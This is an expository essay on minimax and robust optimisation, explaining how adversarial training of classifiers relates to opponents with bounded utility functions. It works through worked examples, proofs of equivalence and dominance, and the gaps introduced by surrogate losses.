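# Robust optimisation over bounded utilities, and when worst-case design is too conservative

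## What does it mean to design for the worst case?

Worst-case design, or minimax design, is a rule for choosing when the consequences depend on something the chooser does not know. The chooser finds the largest loss each option could bring over a stated set of cases, then takes the option whose largest loss is smallest. Statisticians, engineers, planners and people who train machine-learning systems all use it. When outcomes are gains instead of losses, the same rule is called maximin. In *Wald's Mighty Maximin*, Sniedovich traces it from the statistics of the 1940s into many other disciplines.

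In an invented example of the rule, a town has to build either a light or a heavy footbridge before it knows whether the river will flood. The losses below are construction and repair costs, in thousands.

| Option | No flood | Flood | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light bridge | 2 | 20 | 20 |
| Heavy bridge | 8 | 9 | 9 |

Under worst-case design, the town builds the heavy bridge because it costs at most 9, while the alternative could cost 20. This saves the town 11 if the flood comes, but if it never does, the town has spent 8 when 2 would have been enough.

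The worst-case rule depends only on each bridge's largest loss, not on the chance of a flood. The heavy bridge's loss without a flood could rise from 8 to 19 and the rule would still favour it, since its largest loss would still be under 20. A town that trusted some probability p of a flood could instead compare average losses, which are 2 + 18p for the light bridge and 8 + p for the heavy one. The light bridge is then better whenever p is below 6/17, or about 35 per cent. At a 5 per cent chance of flood, the average loss is 2.9 for the light bridge and 8.05 for the heavy one.

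### Classifiers under attack

A classifier is a function f that takes an input x, such as an image stored as a list of numbers, and returns one of K labels. Each input has a true label y. The 0-1 loss, ℓ(y, f(x)), is 1 if the returned label is wrong and 0 if it is right. Inputs arrive at random from a distribution D that the designer does not know exactly. The expected loss is the average of ℓ over D, or the long-run share of mistakes. Ordinary training looks for a classifier with a small expected loss, which Ehrenberg, Ganz and Rosenfeld (2024) call the clean error in *Adversaries With Incentives*. The clean accuracy is one minus the clean error.

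A neural network that classifies clean images accurately can still be very easy to fool with changes too small for a person to notice. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) set out to solve this problem. To define what a defence should achieve, we first have to specify what the opponent can do. The attack budget, Δ, is the set of changes the opponent can make. Often, as in *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness with Conformal Prediction* (2025), it is a ball around the input, made up of all perturbations δ whose size is at most some radius r. Size is most commonly measured as the largest change to any single coordinate. With pixel values from 0 to 1 and r = 0.03, for example, the opponent may shift every pixel at once, but none by more than 0.03.

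Adversarial training then aims at

$$\min_{f}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\Delta}\ \ell\big(y,f(x+\delta)\big)\Big].$$

A classifier's worst-case loss on an input is its loss after the allowed change that does the most damage. Robust optimisation chooses the classifier whose worst-case loss, averaged over all inputs, is smallest.

With the 0-1 loss, the inner maximum equals 1 if any allowed change produces a wrong label. Suppose a classifier works on a single number and answers "positive" above zero, with r = 1. A positive example at 3 is safe, but one at 0.4 counts as an error because the opponent can push it below zero, even though the classifier labels the unaltered example correctly. Robust training therefore has to keep the boundary outside the ball around each example, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that this can take a more complicated boundary.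 Similarly, Mądry and colleagues found that networks needed significantly more capacity to withstand strong attacks than to classify unaltered images.

In practice nobody solves this problem exactly. The 0-1 loss takes only two values, so it gives a training algorithm no slope to follow. Designers replace it with a smooth surrogate loss such as cross-entropy, which grows as the network puts less probability on the true label, and they replace the distribution D with a finite training set. Training then alternates between searching for a damaging perturbation of each example while the network is held fixed and adjusting the network to do better on the perturbed examples. The usual search method, projected gradient descent, repeatedly moves the input a small step in a direction that raises the loss, then moves it back to the nearest allowed point if it has left the budget.

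If the true inner maximum is small, no allowed attack can fool the network, but a vulnerable network may also look robust because the search failed to find a bad perturbation. *From Approximation to Emergence* attributes this danger to weak or badly conditioned attacks. Mądry and colleagues tested their search by restarting it from 100,000 random points around each of five images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. This is decent evidence that similar methods will not find much worse perturbations, though as Mądry and colleagues acknowledge, it cannot rule out an isolated one. Ruling that out requires a proof, and *Which Directions Matter?* (2026) lists several methods that provide one for particular classes of perturbation.

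### The general problem

Adversarial training is one instance of robust optimisation, a branch of applied mathematics about decisions with uncertain data. Its general problem is

$$\min_{z\in Z}\ \max_{p\in P}\ c(z,p),$$

where z is the decision, p is the unknown case, c is the cost, and P is the uncertainty set: the set of cases against which the decision must hold. The two problems match term by term. The classifier is the decision, the perturbation is the unknown, the attack budget is the uncertainty set and the classification loss is the cost. *Small Data, Big Noise* (2026) uses exactly this vocabulary for text, where the uncertainty set around a sentence consists of the sentences one can reach by small changes that preserve its meaning.

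Adversarial training is exactly the general problem if a "case" is a whole plan of attack, meaning a rule that fixes one allowed perturbation for every labelled input. The uncertainty set is then the set of attack plans. The adversarial objective has an average outside the maximum, so it takes the worst case over what the opponent does to each input but not over which inputs turn up. This average of separate worst losses equals the expected loss under the worst plan, because what the opponent does to one input does not limit what it can do to the next, and the worst plan can therefore attack every input as damagingly as possible.

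*Globalized Adversarial Regret Optimization* (Kurtz and van Parys, 2026) states that if the true p lies in P, the cost of a solution will not exceed the smallest worst-case cost that any decision can achieve over P. This guarantee depends heavily on P, which the designer chooses, and it does not apply if the true p lies outside that set. If P is very large, the bound may be too high to be useful.

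### Where the rule came from and why people adopt it

The rule entered statistics with Abraham Wald. His 1939 paper already defined loss functions, risk functions and minimax decision rules, according to the University of St Andrews' short biography, *Abraham Wald*. He developed the theory in *Statistical decision functions which minimize the maximum risk* (Wald, 1945), which also connected it to game theory. *Statistical Decision Functions* (Wald, 1950) contains the mature version. One of its examples is a batch of manufactured goods with an unknown proportion of defective units. An inspector tests a sample and then accepts or rejects the batch. The risk of any inspection procedure, meaning its expected loss plus the cost of testing, depends on that unknown proportion.

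With trustworthy probabilities for the proportion, the inspector could decide by averaging the risk over them. Wald thought that in many problems such probabilities either do not exist or are unknown to the experimenter, and that a minimax procedure then "seems, in general, to be a reasonable solution". He described the problem as a two-player game in which Nature picks the true state, the experimenter picks the procedure, and one player's gain is the other's loss. He thought it perhaps not unreasonable to "behave as if Nature wanted to maximize the risk", though he did not believe Nature was hostile.

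That is a cautious sentence, and I think rightly so: having no probabilities is not evidence that the worst will happen.

 

Wald's theory shows that, under fairly weak conditions, the minimax choice also minimises average loss under the least favourable probabilities, which are those that make the lowest achievable average loss as high as possible. For the two bridges, those probabilities make a flood certain, so a town that follows the minimax rule without naming a probability builds the same bridge as a town sure of a flood.

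Planning problems gave a different reason to design for the worst case. A linear programme chooses quantities to minimise a linear cost subject to linear constraints, and the numbers in those constraints are often uncertain. In 1973 A. L. Soyster considered plans that must satisfy the constraints whatever values the numbers take. Suppose a workshop has 12 kilograms of steel and makes two products, one needing between 1 and 2 kilograms per unit and the other between 3 and 4. In Soyster's formulation, each product has its own uncertainty set, independent of the other's. The robust problem then reduces to an ordinary linear programme with every coefficient at its largest value, so 2 times the first quantity plus 4 times the second must not exceed 12.

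In *Robust Solutions of Uncertain Linear Programs*, a paper from the late 1990s, Ben-Tal and Nemirovski call it "extremely conservative" to assume that every coefficient takes its worst possible value at once. They instead define one uncertainty set for all the coefficients of a constraint together. An ellipsoid, for instance, can exclude the case where all of them are at their worst, and computers can still solve the resulting problem efficiently.

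They nonetheless defended planning for the worst within the set, on the grounds that some constraints allow no violation. Small unforeseen changes in the forces on a bridge can make it severely unstable. A chemical plant cannot recombine more of a component than an earlier stage has produced. Methods that permit a violation at a penalty, or with a small probability, do not suit such problems. This is a good argument for protecting those constraints, but it doesn't extend to every kind of loss. Wald had discussed errors of completely different kinds, one causing deaths and the others losing money, and his theory allowed a narrower remedy, which is to cap the probability of the grave error and then choose among the remaining procedures.

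Adversarial training replaced Nature with a real opponent. Mądry and colleagues centred their work on the minimax formulation, which they traced back to Wald. *P-CAFE* (2025) describes an earlier version from 2015, in which Shaham and colleagues trained neural networks on the worst data in an uncertainty set around each example. In Wald's game, each player chooses without knowing the other's choice, but in adversarial training the opponent moves second and picks the perturbation in response to the finished classifier. If the opponent sees the design and gains exactly what the designer loses, the designer can expect the largest possible loss. Both conditions are necessary. For example, an opponent who sees the design but isn't trying to maximise errors may not use the most damaging perturbation.

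### What "conservative" means

Critics of worst-case design usually complain that it is too conservative. The word has a precise sense. Let $z_{\text{rob}}$ be the worst-case design and p the case that in fact occurs. The design is conservative in that case to the extent of

$$c(z_{\text{rob}},p)-\min_{z\in Z}c(z,p),$$

its extra cost compared with a design made for that very case. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Processing and Learning*, compare the same two costs, and their picture of a robust strategy is a driver who keeps to a low speed however thick or thin the fog. For the heavy bridge the extra cost is 6 without a flood and 0 with one. So a design is conservative relative to a case, and the size of the complaint depends on which cases come up.

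Other writers measure against the nominal solution, which is the best design for the estimated data. *Reducing Conservatism in Robust Optimization* (Roos and den Hertog, 2020) warns that a robust solution can be much worse than the nominal one, and that sometimes the robust problem has no solution. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski give a small example of the second outcome. Two non-negative numbers x₁ and x₂ must add up to 1 and satisfy ax₁ + x₂ ≥ 1 and x₁ + bx₂ ≥ 1. The uncertain coefficients a and b always add up to 2, and each lies between ½ and 1½. If a and b are known, the problem is easy, because x₁ = 1 works when a is at least 1 and x₂ = 1 works otherwise. But if x₁ and x₂ must be chosen before a and b are known, no choice works in every case, because a = ½ forces x₁ to be 0 and b = ½ forces x₂ to be 0, and the two must still add up to 1.

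It is also a little unfair to compare a worst-case design with one made for the actual case, since nobody knew in advance which case that would be. A household has not wasted its insurance premium just because its home did not burn down. The gap in performance between the two designs becomes a real objection when the designer had good grounds for using a smaller uncertainty set, or for giving unlikely cases less weight, and ignored them. Bertsimas and Sim (2001), in *The Price of Robustness*, made the degree of conservatism adjustable. In 1951, Savage had instead proposed minimising the largest value of this gap, now known as regret, still without using probabilities.

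A classifier very often faces no attack, and the fair comparison is then between adversarial training and training on unaltered inputs. Ehrenberg and colleagues report that, on unaltered images from a standard set of small images, an adversarially trained network was 79.8 per cent accurate and an ordinary one 93.1 per cent. If an attacker benefits only from certain mistakes, adversarial training should be compared with training against that attacker. How conservative it is therefore depends on what attackers want, and using the 0-1 loss assumes that they benefit equally from every mistake.

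## In what sense does adversarial training defend against every bounded utility function?

Ehrenberg and colleagues give the example of an opponent who wants a classifier to read a stop sign as a yield sign, but who may not care whether it reads a yield sign as a speed limit sign. Adversarial training does not distinguish between these errors. Ehrenberg and colleagues show that it is equivalent to minimising the largest expected loss that any opponent with utilities between 0 and 1 could cause.

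### Opponents as utility tables

With K classes, an opponent's utility function is a table u with K rows and K columns. The entry u(y, y′) is what the opponent gains when an input of true class y receives the label y′. The opponent knows the true class, sees the finished classifier f, and picks an allowed perturbation that brings the highest utility:

$$\delta_u(x,y)\in\arg\max_{\delta\in\Delta}\ u\big(y,f(x+\delta)\big).$$

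The designer's expected loss against this opponent is

$$L_u(f)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\ell\big(y,f(x+\delta_u(x,y))\big)\Big].$$

The opponent's gain affects the designer's loss only by determining which perturbation the opponent picks. The designer then counts errors as before.

A set of German road-sign images that Ehrenberg and colleagues use has 43 classes, so a utility table for it has 1,849 entries. Three classes are enough to show how the tables work. Let them be stop, yield and speed limit, in that order for both rows and columns. A hostile opponent gains 1 from any error. A single-target opponent gains 1 when the classifier labels a stop sign "yield", and nothing otherwise. An indifferent opponent never gains anything. Their tables are

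$$u_{\text{hostile}}=\begin{pmatrix}0&1&1\\1&0&1\\1&1&0\end{pmatrix},\quad
u_{\text{target}}=\begin{pmatrix}0&1&0\\0&0&0\\0&0&0\end{pmatrix},\quad
u_{\text{indifferent}}=\begin{pmatrix}0&0&0\\0&0&0\\0&0&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

The damage the opponents do depends on which labels they can reach. A label is reachable for an input if some perturbation within the attack budget makes the classifier return it. The table shows five invented signs, all equally common. We assume that an opponent who cannot improve on the unaltered outcome leaves the sign alone. The last three columns give the loss each opponent causes.

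| Sign | True class | Label if unaltered | Reachable labels | Hostile | Single-target | Indifferent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | stop | stop | stop, yield | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | stop | stop | stop, speed limit | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | yield | yield | yield, stop | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | speed limit | speed limit | speed limit | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | yield | speed limit | speed limit, yield | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Expected loss | | | | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

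The hostile opponent changes the classifier's labels for signs 1, 2 and 3 and keeps its existing error on sign 5. The single-target opponent can only use sign 1. Sign 2 is also a stop sign, but no allowed change makes the classifier call it a yield sign. The indifferent opponent's 0.2 is the clean error.

### The equivalence and its proof

Write [0,1]^(K×K) for the set of all K-by-K tables with entries between 0 and 1. This is the largest incentive uncertainty set that Ehrenberg and colleagues consider, and their result is

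$$\min_f\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\Delta}\ell\big(y,f(x+\delta)\big)\Big]\;=\;\min_f\ \max_{u\in[0,1]^{K\times K}}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\ell\big(y,f(x+\delta_u(x,y))\big)\Big].$$

The left side is adversarial training with the 0-1 loss. We can prove the equality by comparing the two quantities being minimised for an arbitrary classifier f.

No opponent can cause an average loss greater than the adversarial loss. For any table u, the perturbation δ_u(x, y) is within the attack budget, so the loss it causes on each input is at most the largest loss that any allowed perturbation causes on that input. The same bound therefore holds for the average over inputs.

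The hostile opponent causes exactly the adversarial loss because its utility table is identical to the 0-1 loss, so maximising its utility maximises the loss on every input. The table's entries are 0 and 1, so it belongs to the set of bounded utilities.

For every classifier, the largest expected loss over all tables therefore equals the adversarial loss, so the same classifiers minimise both. In the road-sign example, sign 4 has no reachable wrong label, so the expected loss is at most 0.8 for every table.

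On the left side of the equation, the worst perturbation is chosen separately for each input, while on the right a single table applies to the whole distribution. Both do equal damage because the hostile table is the worst on every input at once and, as Ehrenberg and colleagues put it, "irrespective of the data distribution". One would normally expect a single table to do less damage. Among narrower opponents, which one does more harm can depend on the distribution. For example, an opponent who targets stop signs may do more harm than one who targets speed limits if stop signs are more common.

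The proof that no opponent can cause a loss above the adversarial loss requires only that the perturbation stay within the budget, whatever the opponent's utility. So the same upper bound applies to an opponent who chooses at random, misjudges the classifier, or has a utility that depends on more than the two labels. It also applies to a crowd whose members want different things. *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (Sundaram, Vullikanti and colleagues, 2020) describes such a crowd from the early months of the COVID-19 pandemic, when simple rules decided who should be tested. Some people with paid leave wanted a test, while some on lower incomes without leave wanted to avoid one.

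"Defending against every utility function" therefore means that the same upper bound on damage applies to all of them. If a classifier's adversarial error is 30 per cent, no opponent with the same attack budget can make it err more often than that. Another classifier may do better against any opponent except the hostile one. The bound does not cover an opponent who tampers with the training data.

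### Utilities that reward correct labels

Ehrenberg and colleagues justify the result differently. They argue that every entry of the hostile table is at least as large as the same entry in any other table in the set. This is false because the hostile table has zeros on its diagonal, where the label is correct, while other tables in the set can have any number up to 1 there.

One of the paper's own utilities is a counterexample. It represents an opponent who ranks the classes and gains 1 from any label ranked at least as high as the true one. The true label meets that condition, so every diagonal entry is 1. Ehrenberg and colleagues note in an appendix that such opponents can correct the classifier's errors.

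The basic model of strategic classification is another counterexample. Strategic classification studies people who alter their own data to obtain a favourable decision, such as a loan or a university place. In *The Strategic Perceptron* (Ahmadi, Beyhaghi and colleagues, 2020), for example, everyone gains 1 from a positive label and 0 from a negative one. With the negative class first, both rows of the table are (0, 1). A qualified applicant therefore gains 1 from a correct label, whereas the corresponding entry in the hostile table is 0.

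Such opponents can even reduce the classifier's loss. In the road-sign example, an opponent who gains 1 from every correct label would alter sign 5 so that the classifier recognises it as a yield sign, which lowers the expected loss from the clean error of 0.2 to zero. Levanon and Rosenfeld (2022), in *Generalized Strategic Classification and the Case of Aligned Incentives*, study this situation in services such as recommendation systems, whose users want accurate predictions. They call incentives aligned when some classifier makes no more errors on the altered inputs than the best classifier makes on unaltered ones. In a simulation where users had only a noisy idea of their own true label, incentives were aligned at most noise levels.

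The theorem still holds because neither half of the proof depends on comparing the sizes of tables. Such a comparison would not be enough even if every diagonal were zero, because a larger table means that the opponent gains more, while the theorem is about the loss the opponent causes. For example, an opponent whose utilities are one tenth of the hostile opponent's would choose the same perturbations and cause the same loss.

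The harm an indifferent opponent can do depends on how it breaks ties, since it has no reason to prefer one perturbation to another. Ehrenberg and colleagues assume that it makes no change, so it causes only the clean error. Sundaram and colleagues generally assume that an opponent may pick any of its equally good options, and they plan for the worst one. If changes cost nothing, the indifferent opponent in the example could then cause a loss of 0.8, as much as the hostile one. The equivalence holds under either convention, since all of the hostile opponent's best options on a given input cause the same loss. But it would be odd to treat an opponent with no preferences as hostile, and even a tiny cost for altering inputs removes the problem. Sundaram and colleagues obtain ordinary classification as the case where nobody has a preference and every change costs something.

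### What the bound on utility does

When the attack budget is fixed, bounding the utility function has no effect on the opponent's choices. The opponent only compares entries in the row for the true class, so only their order matters. Multiplying every entry by 1,000 would not change which perturbations it picks. Ehrenberg and colleagues also observe that an opponent's behaviour depends on the order of its targets and not on their values. Any finite table of real numbers can be rescaled to fit between 0 and 1 without changing that order, so here "every bounded utility function" means every utility function. With three classes, each row allows 13 rankings, counting ties, so the infinitely many possible tables define only 13³ = 2,197 different kinds of opponent.

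The scale of a utility function starts to matter when the utility is compared with a fixed quantity. In *Robust Stackelberg Equilibria*, Gan, Han and colleagues (2023) study games in which a leader commits to a strategy and a follower may choose any response whose utility is within a fixed margin of the best one. A margin of 0.1 is a tenth of the range if utilities run from 0 to 1, but only a ten-thousandth if they run from 0 to 1,000. They therefore put all utilities on the 0-to-1 scale first.

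For classifiers, the natural comparison is with the cost of altering an input. Suppose that there is no fixed attack budget, but a perturbation δ costs the opponent c(δ), and leaving the input alone costs nothing. The opponent now maximises u(y, f(x+δ)) − c(δ). It can always keep u(y, f(x)) by doing nothing, so any perturbation it chooses must satisfy

$$c(\delta)\ \le\ u\big(y,f(x+\delta)\big)-u\big(y,f(x)\big)\ \le\ 1.$$

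The last step holds because both utilities lie between 0 and 1. If the cost is linear, c(δ) = κ‖δ‖, where κ is the price per unit of distance, then

$$\|\delta\|\ \le\ \frac{1}{\kappa}.$$

If utilities instead lie in an interval of length B, the limit is B/κ. The bound on utility therefore bounds how far inputs can move, and it replaces the attack budget.

The equivalence also holds here. Every opponent with utilities between 0 and 1 stays inside the ball of radius 1/κ. The hostile opponent will accept any cost up to 1 to turn a correct label into a wrong one, so it succeeds whenever that ball contains a wrong label. Adversarial training with radius 1/κ therefore minimises the largest expected loss over all these opponents. The only unsettled case is an input whose nearest wrong label costs exactly 1 to reach. Ahmadi and colleagues assume that an agent in this position moves, while *One-Shot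 Strategic Classification Under Unknown Costs* (Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld, 2024) assumes that it stays put. The difference matters only if a noticeable share of inputs lies exactly at that distance.

The same calculation explains why papers in the field give different limits. Ahmadi and colleagues value the desired label at 1 and get a maximum distance of 1/κ. *The Active and Noise-Tolerant Strategic Perceptron* (Balcan and Beyhaghi, 2025) uses the same values. *Mistake, Manipulation and Margin Guarantees in Online Strategic Classification* (2024) uses the labels −1 and +1 as the utilities, so the gain from switching is 2 and the limit is 2/κ. Levanon and Rosenfeld's hostile users gain 1 from an error but lose only half a unit of utility per unit of distance, so they can move by up to 2.

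The cost need not be linear in distance. For any cost that is a non-decreasing function of distance, Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld define the reach as the largest distance whose cost does not exceed the utility at stake. If the cost is the square of the distance, a gain of 1 gives a reach of 1 and a gain of 4 gives a reach of 2. If the cost is ln(1 + distance), a gain of 1 gives a reach of about 1.7 and a gain of 4 gives about 54. If every change has the same cost, below 1, regardless of distance, bounding utility at 1 does not limit movement at all. Whether the bound is a strong assumption therefore depends largely on the cost function.

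With a penalty on distance, the size of each utility also matters. Suppose that the nearest wrong labels for road signs 1, 2 and 3 lie at distances 0.4, 0.9 and 0.6, and that the penalty per unit of distance is κ = 1. A hostile opponent who gains 1 from each error changes all three labels and causes a loss of 0.8, as before. If it gains only 0.5 from each error, the penalty for changing sign 2 or 3 exceeds the gain, so it changes only sign 1 and the loss falls to 0.4. Under a fixed budget of radius 1, both opponents would cause a loss of 0.8. An opponent may also choose a label with lower utility because it is closer. If "yield" is worth 1 at a distance of 0.9 and "speed limit" is worth 0.4 at a distance of 0.1, the net gains are 0.1 and 0.3, so the opponent chooses "speed limit".

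Vorobeychik, in *The Many Faces of Adversarial Machine Learning* (2023), argues that most versions of strategic classification are mathematically identical to adversarial learning, differing mainly in the conventional choice of cost function. He notes that a cost term in the opponent's objective can replace a hard limit on cost. The two versions match for the hostile opponent with a gain of 1, except on inputs exactly at the limit, but they can differ for other opponents. Under a hard limit, someone with only a faint preference for an error will use the whole budget to get it, whereas with a cost term the same person barely changes their input. A hard limit seems reasonable for pixel changes that have almost no downside for the opponent as long as nobody notices them, but it poorly describes students who pay for test preparation.

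### What happens when training uses a surrogate loss?

The equivalence concerns the 0-1 loss, but adversarial training in practice searches for perturbations that raise a surrogate such as cross-entropy. *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (Robey, Pappas and colleagues, 2023) shows that maximising the surrogate can select a different perturbation from maximising the 0-1 loss. Suppose there are ten classes and two possible perturbations, with numbers chosen to fit the paper's example. After perturbation A, the network gives the true class a probability of 11 per cent, one other class 9 per cent and the remaining eight 10 per cent each. After perturbation B, it gives the true class 49 per cent and one wrong class 51 per cent. Only B causes an error, but an opponent who maximises cross-entropy picks A, because the cross-entropy is about 2.2 for A and about 0.7 for B.

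This opponent's choice depends on the network's probabilities as well as the label, so no utility table describes it. Because it stays within the attack budget, the loss it causes cannot exceed the adversarial loss and may well be lower. A network that performs well against it could still fail against the hostile opponent, or even against one with a single target.

Robey and colleagues' conclusion that the surrogate "voids all guarantees" of robustness is a little too strong. If the largest cross-entropy over all allowed perturbations of an input is below ln 2, or about 0.69, the model always gives the true class more than half the probability, so no opponent can cause an error on that input. But a larger value does not show whether an error is possible, and a search may miss the largest value.

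Their remedy is to search separately for the perturbation that raises each wrong class's score furthest above the true class's score, and keep the most successful one. In terms of utility tables, this replaces the hostile opponent with K − 1 single-target opponents. It loses nothing, because the hostile opponent can cause an error exactly when at least one single-target opponent can reach its target. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, this attack matched AutoAttack, a much more elaborate robustness test.

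## When does a defence against the worst opponent cover weaker ones?

A classifier trained against the worst opponent will mostly meet weaker opponents, or none. People often call it "covered" against them. If they mean that a weaker opponent will do this classifier no more damage than the worst one would, they are right whenever the uncertainty set includes the weaker cases. But they are usually wrong if they mean that no other classifier would have done better against the weaker opponent.

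In the footbridge example, the heavy bridge never costs more than its worst-case figure, but the light one would have been cheaper without a flood. The same can happen with classifiers. Suppose a designer has only two options, with these invented expected losses.

| Classifier | No attack | Single-target opponent | Hostile opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.60 |
| Robust | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.30 |

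Worst-case design picks the robust classifier because its maximum loss is 0.30, compared with 0.60 for the plain classifier. The robust classifier's loss in the milder cases is also at most 0.30, since the maximum over part of a set cannot exceed the maximum over the whole set. But the plain classifier does better in both of those cases, and this doesn't affect the choice because worst-case design compares only maximum losses.

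### The chain of minimum losses

Ehrenberg and colleagues put the smallest achievable losses in order. For an incentive uncertainty set U,

$$\min_f \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(y,f(x))\big]\;\le\;\min_f\max_{u\in U}L_u(f)\;\le\;\min_f\max_{u\in[0,1]^{K\times K}}L_u(f).$$

These are the smallest clean, strategic and adversarial errors. In the table, they are 0.10, 0.15 and 0.30 when U contains only the single-target opponent. The three minima may come from different classifiers, as they do here.

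To derive the right-hand inequality, let g be the classifier with the smallest adversarial error. Its strategic error is no larger than its adversarial error, because U is a subset of the set of all tables. The smallest strategic error of any classifier is at most g's strategic error, so it is at most the smallest adversarial error.

The left-hand inequality follows in the same way if no opponent in U ever reduces a classifier's errors. This requires two assumptions. First, a correct label must earn the opponent nothing, which Ehrenberg and colleagues ensure by setting u(y, y) = 0. If the classifier mislabels an unmodified input, an opponent who can gain will then move it to a label with positive utility, which must be another wrong one. Second, an opponent who cannot gain must leave the input alone, because moving it might correct the error by accident. Ehrenberg and colleagues state this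 second assumption only for the opponent who never gains anything, but the inequality needs it for every opponent, on each input where that opponent cannot gain.

If opponents want correct labels, the left-hand inequality can fail badly. Suppose all applicants have the same data, x = 0, and half of them are truly positive. Every classifier mislabels half of them, so the smallest clean error is 0.5. Now suppose the applicants know their own type, want a correct label and can change x by up to 1. If a classifier labels applicants positive when x is above 0.5, the positive applicants move above 0.5, the others stay at 0, and the error is zero.

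The chain compares exact minima over the same class of classifiers, under exact attacks. Nobody has measured these quantities for a neural network. Published accuracies depend on whichever network training produced and on attacks that may be inexact, so they can violate the chain without refuting it.

### Can one utility function stand in for many?

Training against a large set of opponents can take a lot of work. If every opponent has one target per class, ten classes allow 9¹⁰, or about 3.5 billion, different opponents. Ehrenberg and colleagues therefore look for a single utility function u\* to represent a whole set. They argue that training against u\* protects against every utility function u that satisfies u(y, y′) ≤ u\*(y, y′) for every pair of classes.

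What the argument needs is dominance. One opponent dominates another if it causes every classifier at least as much loss. If u\* dominates u, then a classifier's loss against u\* is an upper bound on its loss against u. A larger table does not always bring dominance, but it does under the following conditions:

- a correct label earns either opponent nothing, and no label earns less than nothing;
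- an opponent with nothing to gain leaves the input alone;
- every error costs the defender the same;
- both opponents have the same attack budget.

For the proof, fix a classifier f and an input x of class y. We have to show that if the opponent with utility u causes an error, so does the opponent with utility u\*.

Suppose first that f already mislabels x. If the u\* opponent has nothing to gain by moving x, it leaves the error in place. Otherwise, it moves x so that f gives it a label with positive utility. The correct label has zero utility, so the new label is also wrong.

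Now suppose that f labels x correctly and the u opponent causes an error. That opponent must have moved the input, so it could reach some label y′ with u(y, y′) > 0. The u\* opponent can also reach y′, and u\*(y, y′) is at least as large, so it can gain too. It therefore picks a label with higher utility than the correct one, which must be a wrong label. The two opponents may pick different wrong labels, but every error adds the same loss. Averaging over inputs gives L_u(f) ≤ L_{u\*}(f) for every classifier f.

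The proof never uses the size of a payoff, only whether it is positive. Let T_u(y) be the set of labels that pay the opponent something when the true class is y, and let R_f(x) be the set of labels it can reach from x. Under the four conditions,

$$L_u(f)=\Pr\big[f(x)\neq y\ \text{ or }\ R_f(x)\cap T_u(y)\neq\emptyset\big].$$

So u\* dominates u whenever every target of u is also a target of u\*. An opponent who earns 0.01 from each error dominates all the others, even though the payoffs in its table are smaller than most of theirs. With three classes, each true class has two wrong labels and therefore four possible sets of targets, so there are only 4³ = 64 kinds of opponent to distinguish.

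This makes some sets easy to defend against. Ehrenberg and colleagues consider opponents who only want errors within a category, such as mistaking one animal for another. A table that assigns 1 to every such error includes all their targets. That table also belongs to the set, so training against it alone gives the same objective as training against the whole set.

Opponents with one target per class have no such representative. In the road-sign example, an opponent with a single target for stop signs fools the classifier on sign 1 if the target is "yield" and on sign 2 if the target is "speed limit", but never on both. A table that dominates both opponents must include both targets, so an opponent with that table fools the classifier on both signs. Training against that table is safe, though more conservative than the set requires.

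The claim about larger tables fails without the conditions. Suppose u\* is 0.9 when the classifier reads a stop sign correctly and 0.8 when it reads "yield", while u is 0 and 0.8 in the same cases. Then u is nowhere larger than u\*. If the classifier reads a stop sign correctly but an allowed change would make it read "yield", the u\* opponent leaves the sign alone, because the change would lower its utility from 0.9 to 0.8, while the u opponent attacks. On stop signs, a designer who trains against u\* never sees a harmful attack, so the training provides no defence against u.

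Ehrenberg and colleagues nearly run into this problem with their class-ranking opponent, whose utility table gives a correct label a value of 1. If the table is taken literally, the opponent never disturbs a correct label, because it already has the maximum utility. Their experiments must have excluded the true label from its targets, since its attacks lower the accuracy of an adversarially trained network from 81.7 to 58.5 per cent.

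Unequal losses cause a different failure. Suppose the defender loses 10 when an input is mistaken for class a and 1 when it is mistaken for class b. Let u\* assign 0.5 to a and 1 to b, and let u assign 0.5 to a and 0 to b. Both assign 0 to correct labels. If both a and b are within reach, the u\* opponent chooses b and the defender loses 1. The u opponent chooses a and the defender loses 10, even though no utility in u is higher than its counterpart in u\*. An opponent whose utilities equal the defender's losses still causes at least as much loss as any other opponent, because it picks the reachable outcome with the largest loss on each input. When an opponent's utilities differ from the defender's losses, unequal losses can even break the left-hand side of the chain, because the opponent may reduce the defender's loss by turning a mistake with a loss of 10 into one with a loss of 1.

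The second condition matters too, because opponents with nothing to gain could otherwise do as much harm as the hostile one.

Comparing tables entry by entry does make sense when opponents face a penalty for distance instead of a fixed budget. Any change that gains the u opponent more than the penalty also does so for the u\* opponent, so the larger table, u\*, dominates if the other conditions hold. Having the same targets is no longer enough, because the penalty will deter an opponent with smaller gains from making some of the changes.

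### Attackers who maximise the wrong loss

The hostile opponent dominates all others, but training rarely uses it. The usual attack maximises cross-entropy, which may be higher for a harmless perturbation than for one that causes an error, as in the ten-class example above.

Robey and colleagues attribute the problem to attackers maximising an upper bound on the error. Cross-entropy, suitably scaled, is never smaller than the 0-1 loss, so minimising it limits the defender's errors. But an attacker who maximises it may cause no errors, because cross-entropy can rise while the 0-1 loss stays at zero.

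Their second example shows this with an actual classifier and attack budget. The classifier takes an input with two coordinates, gives its three classes the scores −x₂, −x₁ and x₁, and predicts the class with the highest score. The input is (0, −1), its true class is the first, and the attacker may move it by a distance of up to 0.8. The cross-entropies below follow from the scores.

| Change to the input | Scores | Cross-entropy | Label |
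|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1, 0, 0 | 0.55 | class 1 (correct) |
| (0, 0.8) | 0.20, 0, 0 | 0.97 | class 1 (correct) |
| (0.57, 0.57) | 0.43, −0.57, 0.57 | 0.92 | class 3 (wrong) |

The second row shows the highest cross-entropy that any allowed change can produce. That change uses the whole budget to lower the correct class's score, which leaves the two wrong classes sharing the remaining probability equally. The change in the third row produces slightly lower cross-entropy but gives one wrong class the highest score.

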